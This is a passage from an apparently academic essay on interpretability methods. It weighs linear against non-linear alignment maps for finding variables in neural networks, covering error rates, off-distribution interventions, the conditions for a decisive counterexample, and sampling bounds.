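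This is the clearest evidence so far that linear maps can reject a false algorithm that large non-linear maps accept. But Sutter and colleagues put each variable in its own group of neurons, which guaranteed that some linear map could find it. The experiment therefore provides evidence about false positives, but not about how often linear maps miss a variable. It also did not match the capacity of the maps, so a much smaller RevNet might have rejected the false algorithm too.

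To measure how often linear maps miss variables, we would need to build variables into networks in non-linear form. The same training procedure could do this if we replaced the two groups of neurons with the coordinates of a small, fixed RevNet. Linear maps should miss at least some of these variables. We could then test whether any class of non-linear maps finds them without also accepting rival algorithms. If none did, we would have a reason to keep using linear maps even if networks sometimes encode variables non-linearly, because no other tool would be reliable. If a class of small RevNets did, we would no longer have that reason.

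Sutter and colleagues also trained networks on this task in the usual way, without building in either algorithm. These networks, unlike those with a built-in code, can be used to study what ordinary training produces. In the last two layers, the split algorithm's IIA with linear maps rose at first and then fell, while with RevNets it stayed nearly perfect. They hypothesize that the network may store the variables in a simple form early in training and in a non-linear form later. The network might instead have stopped using those variables, since RevNets often exceeded 80% IIA on this task even with random networks. It would be easier to judge between these explanations if we knew how often RevNets of each size produce high IIA when a network doesn't use the variables.

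Someone with a simplicity prior could also use those error rates to work out how far to change their mind. After the failed search of layer 5, the team's probabilities were 13% for linear encoding, 22% for non-linear encoding and 65% for absence. Suppose a small RevNet then finds X, and tests on known networks have shown that RevNets of this size succeed 90% of the time when the variable is present in either form and 10% of the time when it is absent. The probability of non-linear encoding rises to 52%, and the probability of absence falls to 17%. If the team had used a large RevNet that succeeds 80% of the time when the variable is absent, non-linear encoding would rise only to 23%, and absence would still be 63%.

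### Staying within the normal range

A swap may work only by pushing the network outside the range of states that ordinary inputs produce. As *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* explains, such a departure is harmless if the later layers ignore it. Suppose a swap changes the activations *h* by an extra amount *v*, and the next layer multiplies them by a matrix W. If W*v* = 0, then

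W(*h* + *v*) = W*h*,

so everything computed from this product is the same as it would have been without *v*.

The paper illustrates a harmful departure with a small network that sorts inputs into classes A and B. The experimenter adds the average difference between the two classes' activations to a B input. The network then outputs A, so the intervention seems to work. But for one of the two B inputs, the new output comes entirely from a hidden unit that is inactive on every ordinary input of either class. In an extended version of the network, the same intervention can also produce a third output, C, when a context signal is between 0.75 and 1, though signals that weak do not normally produce C. An experimenter who tested only weaker signals would miss the problem.

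Researchers can discourage such departures while they search for a map. For each swap, they collect ordinary activations that have the variable values the swap is meant to produce, and average them to get a target *t*. They then add a penalty to the search,

½‖b′ − *t*‖² − ½cos(b′, *t*),

where b′ is the state after the swap and the cosine measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. On a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small amount of this penalty brought the swapped states closer to the normal range without lowering IIA. This favours linear maps, because it shows that at least some of their success doesn't depend on the more extreme states.

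In a simpler, artificial task, the experimenters trained linear maps on a version of the penalty alone. They measured departures from the normal range by the earth mover's distance, which is the least work needed to reshape one cloud of points into another. The distance was 0.007, compared with 0.032 for ordinary DAS, and IIA stayed above 99%. The new maps also worked better on classes left out of training. At least in this task, maps with larger departures tended to have lower IIA on those classes, and the size of the departures accounted for 73% of the variation in that IIA.

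All of these maps were linear, so no one has yet compared them with non-linear maps. On the grid task, researchers could swap the row alone, once with a linear map and once with a non-linear map that follows the curved sheet. If later layers responded wrongly to the linear swap and correctly to the non-linear one, that would count against linear maps.

However, non-linear maps can also pass this test too easily. For swaps in a single layer, someone can build an unrestricted map that puts each mixture of base and source as close as they like to the activations of some ordinary input with the required answer. An entirely artificial map could therefore stay within the normal range, which is harder for a rotation to do. A non-linear map's success here would be weak evidence unless the map also did well on new inputs and known networks.

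### A decisive counterexample

One variable could refute the claim that networks encode every variable linearly. To be convincing, it would have to meet these conditions:

1. **The researchers specify the variable in advance.** They choose a pretrained model that does a task well, and an algorithm for the task that contains the variable X. They don't choose X because a search happened to find it.
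2. **No linear map aligns X.** The search covers every layer that might hold X, allows different numbers of dimensions and includes general invertible matrices as well as rotations. The same procedure finds other variables in the same model, so we know that it works there.
3. **A small non-linear map does align X.** The researchers fix the limit on its size before the search, preferably by matching its capacity to that of the linear maps.
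4. **The alignment transfers.** It works on new inputs that separate X from the variables that usually accompany it, and it helps to predict the model's mistakes. Changes to X also combine correctly with changes to the algorithm's other variables.
5. **The non-linear search fails where it should.** It doesn't align the algorithm with random networks, and it doesn't align rival algorithms with the trained model.
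6. **Removing X removes the behaviour.** The model loses the ability that depends on X and keeps the abilities that don't.

The second condition is the hardest to establish, because a search can fail for many reasons. When Sutter and colleagues trained an alignment map on their smallest language model, the map's error stayed flat between about 4,000 and 6,000 steps and then dropped suddenly. A team that stopped after 5,000 steps would have reported a failure. That model had random weights, but searches of trained models could stall in the same way. A mathematical argument like the one for the re-encoded circuit would be better evidence than any number of failed searches. Showing that the states of X are arranged so that no linear swap can be right for every combination of base and source would rule out a missed solution.

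The sixth condition is needed because a swap can change a model's answer without showing that the model depends on the state we changed. As Joshi and colleagues put it, the intervention may be sufficient for the behaviour without being necessary. To test for necessity, the researchers could use the non-linear map to replace X with its value on a randomly chosen input, which would be less likely to damage the model than setting the coordinates to zero. If X matters, the model's accuracy on the task should fall to about the level expected if X carried no information. As a control, the researchers could make equally large changes elsewhere in the layer.

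If the behaviour survived the removal of X, this wouldn't vindicate linear maps, because the model might have a second pathway that produces the same behaviour. Joshi and colleagues note that a claim of necessity for a particular input depends on what we hold fixed, so the researchers would have to say whether they let other pathways respond to the removal. They could then try removing X from several places at once.

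Some known cases meet a few of these conditions. The non-linear map for recipients works with new names on the trained model and fails on the random one, but a linear map also does reasonably well, so the case doesn't meet the second condition. Linear maps fail on onion codes, but those come from small recurrent networks rather than a pretrained language model.

### Redefining the variable

A defender of linear maps could accept all the results and reply that X was the wrong variable. Perhaps X combines two variables, Y and Z, that do have linear subspaces, as "black" did in the Othello network. Some linear replacement always exists, so without limits on this reply, no evidence could refute the restriction.

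Joshi and colleagues distinguish the quantity a researcher asks about from the quantity the evidence identifies. Here, the researchers asked whether the model encodes X linearly, and finding that it encodes Y and Z linearly is evidence about a different question. (Such slips may be common. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, they judged that about half could be read as saying more than the evidence supported, although they note that some of the wording may just be convention.) The claim that the model encodes every variable linearly, including X, would remain refuted, but the defender could still hold that the model linearly encodes all the variables *it uses*.

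We can often test this narrower claim. Suppose Y and Z are single bits and X is true when they agree, so X is true both when the bits are 1 and 1 and when they are 0 and 0. We replace one of these states with the other. If the later layers respond differently, they use more than X, and the defender's replacement may be right. In the re-encoded circuit, for example, going from 1 and 1 to 0 and 0 changes the output from yes to no. The right equality is the same in both states, so the circuit must be using something else.

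If the later layers don't distinguish between the two states in which the bits agree, or between the two in which the bits disagree, then X is the only information in those bits that affects the model's behaviour. A linear search for X still fails, so its failure doesn't show that the layer lacks X, which is the inference researchers need the linear hypothesis to support. The defender could still describe the layer as storing Y and Z, which a later layer combines into X. That description is possible, but it wouldn't make the inference valid.

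A replacement should also preserve what made the original algorithm useful. For onion codes, we could replace "the symbol in each position" with "the total weight of each symbol", which is linear, but changing one symbol in the sequence would usually require changing two variables. As with Othello, a replacement is more convincing if researchers have an independent reason to propose it and can test it in a new experiment.

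Sometimes no available experiment can distinguish a linear description from a non-linear one. The two then belong to what Joshi and colleagues call an equivalence class, a set of hypotheses that the evidence can't distinguish. Choosing between them is a convention in Poincaré's sense, at least until someone devises a new intervention that separates them. The dispute is worth pursuing only when the descriptions predict different results.

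### From one variable to most variables

Even a counterexample that met these objections would not settle whether networks encode most variables linearly. To test that, researchers would need to sample variables without regard to how networks encode them. They might draw variables at random from algorithms that psychologists and linguists have already proposed for a range of tasks, then search for each variable with both linear and small non-linear maps.

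Suppose that *n* variables in the sample meet the tests for being present in a model, and that all of them turn out to be linear. If the sample is random, we can be 95% confident that the share of non-linear variables among all such variables is below

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For 20 variables the limit is about 14%, and for 60 it is about 5%. Such a result would come as close to vindicating the linear restriction as experiments can. It would justify treating a failed linear search as evidence that the variable is absent, for variables and models like those in the sample, and it would give the simplicity prior empirical support.

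If 5 of the 20 were non-linear instead, the claim about "most" variables might still hold, but the restriction would be much less useful. A linear search could miss a quarter of the variables present even if it made no mistakes about the others, so failing to find a variable would be much weaker evidence that it was absent.
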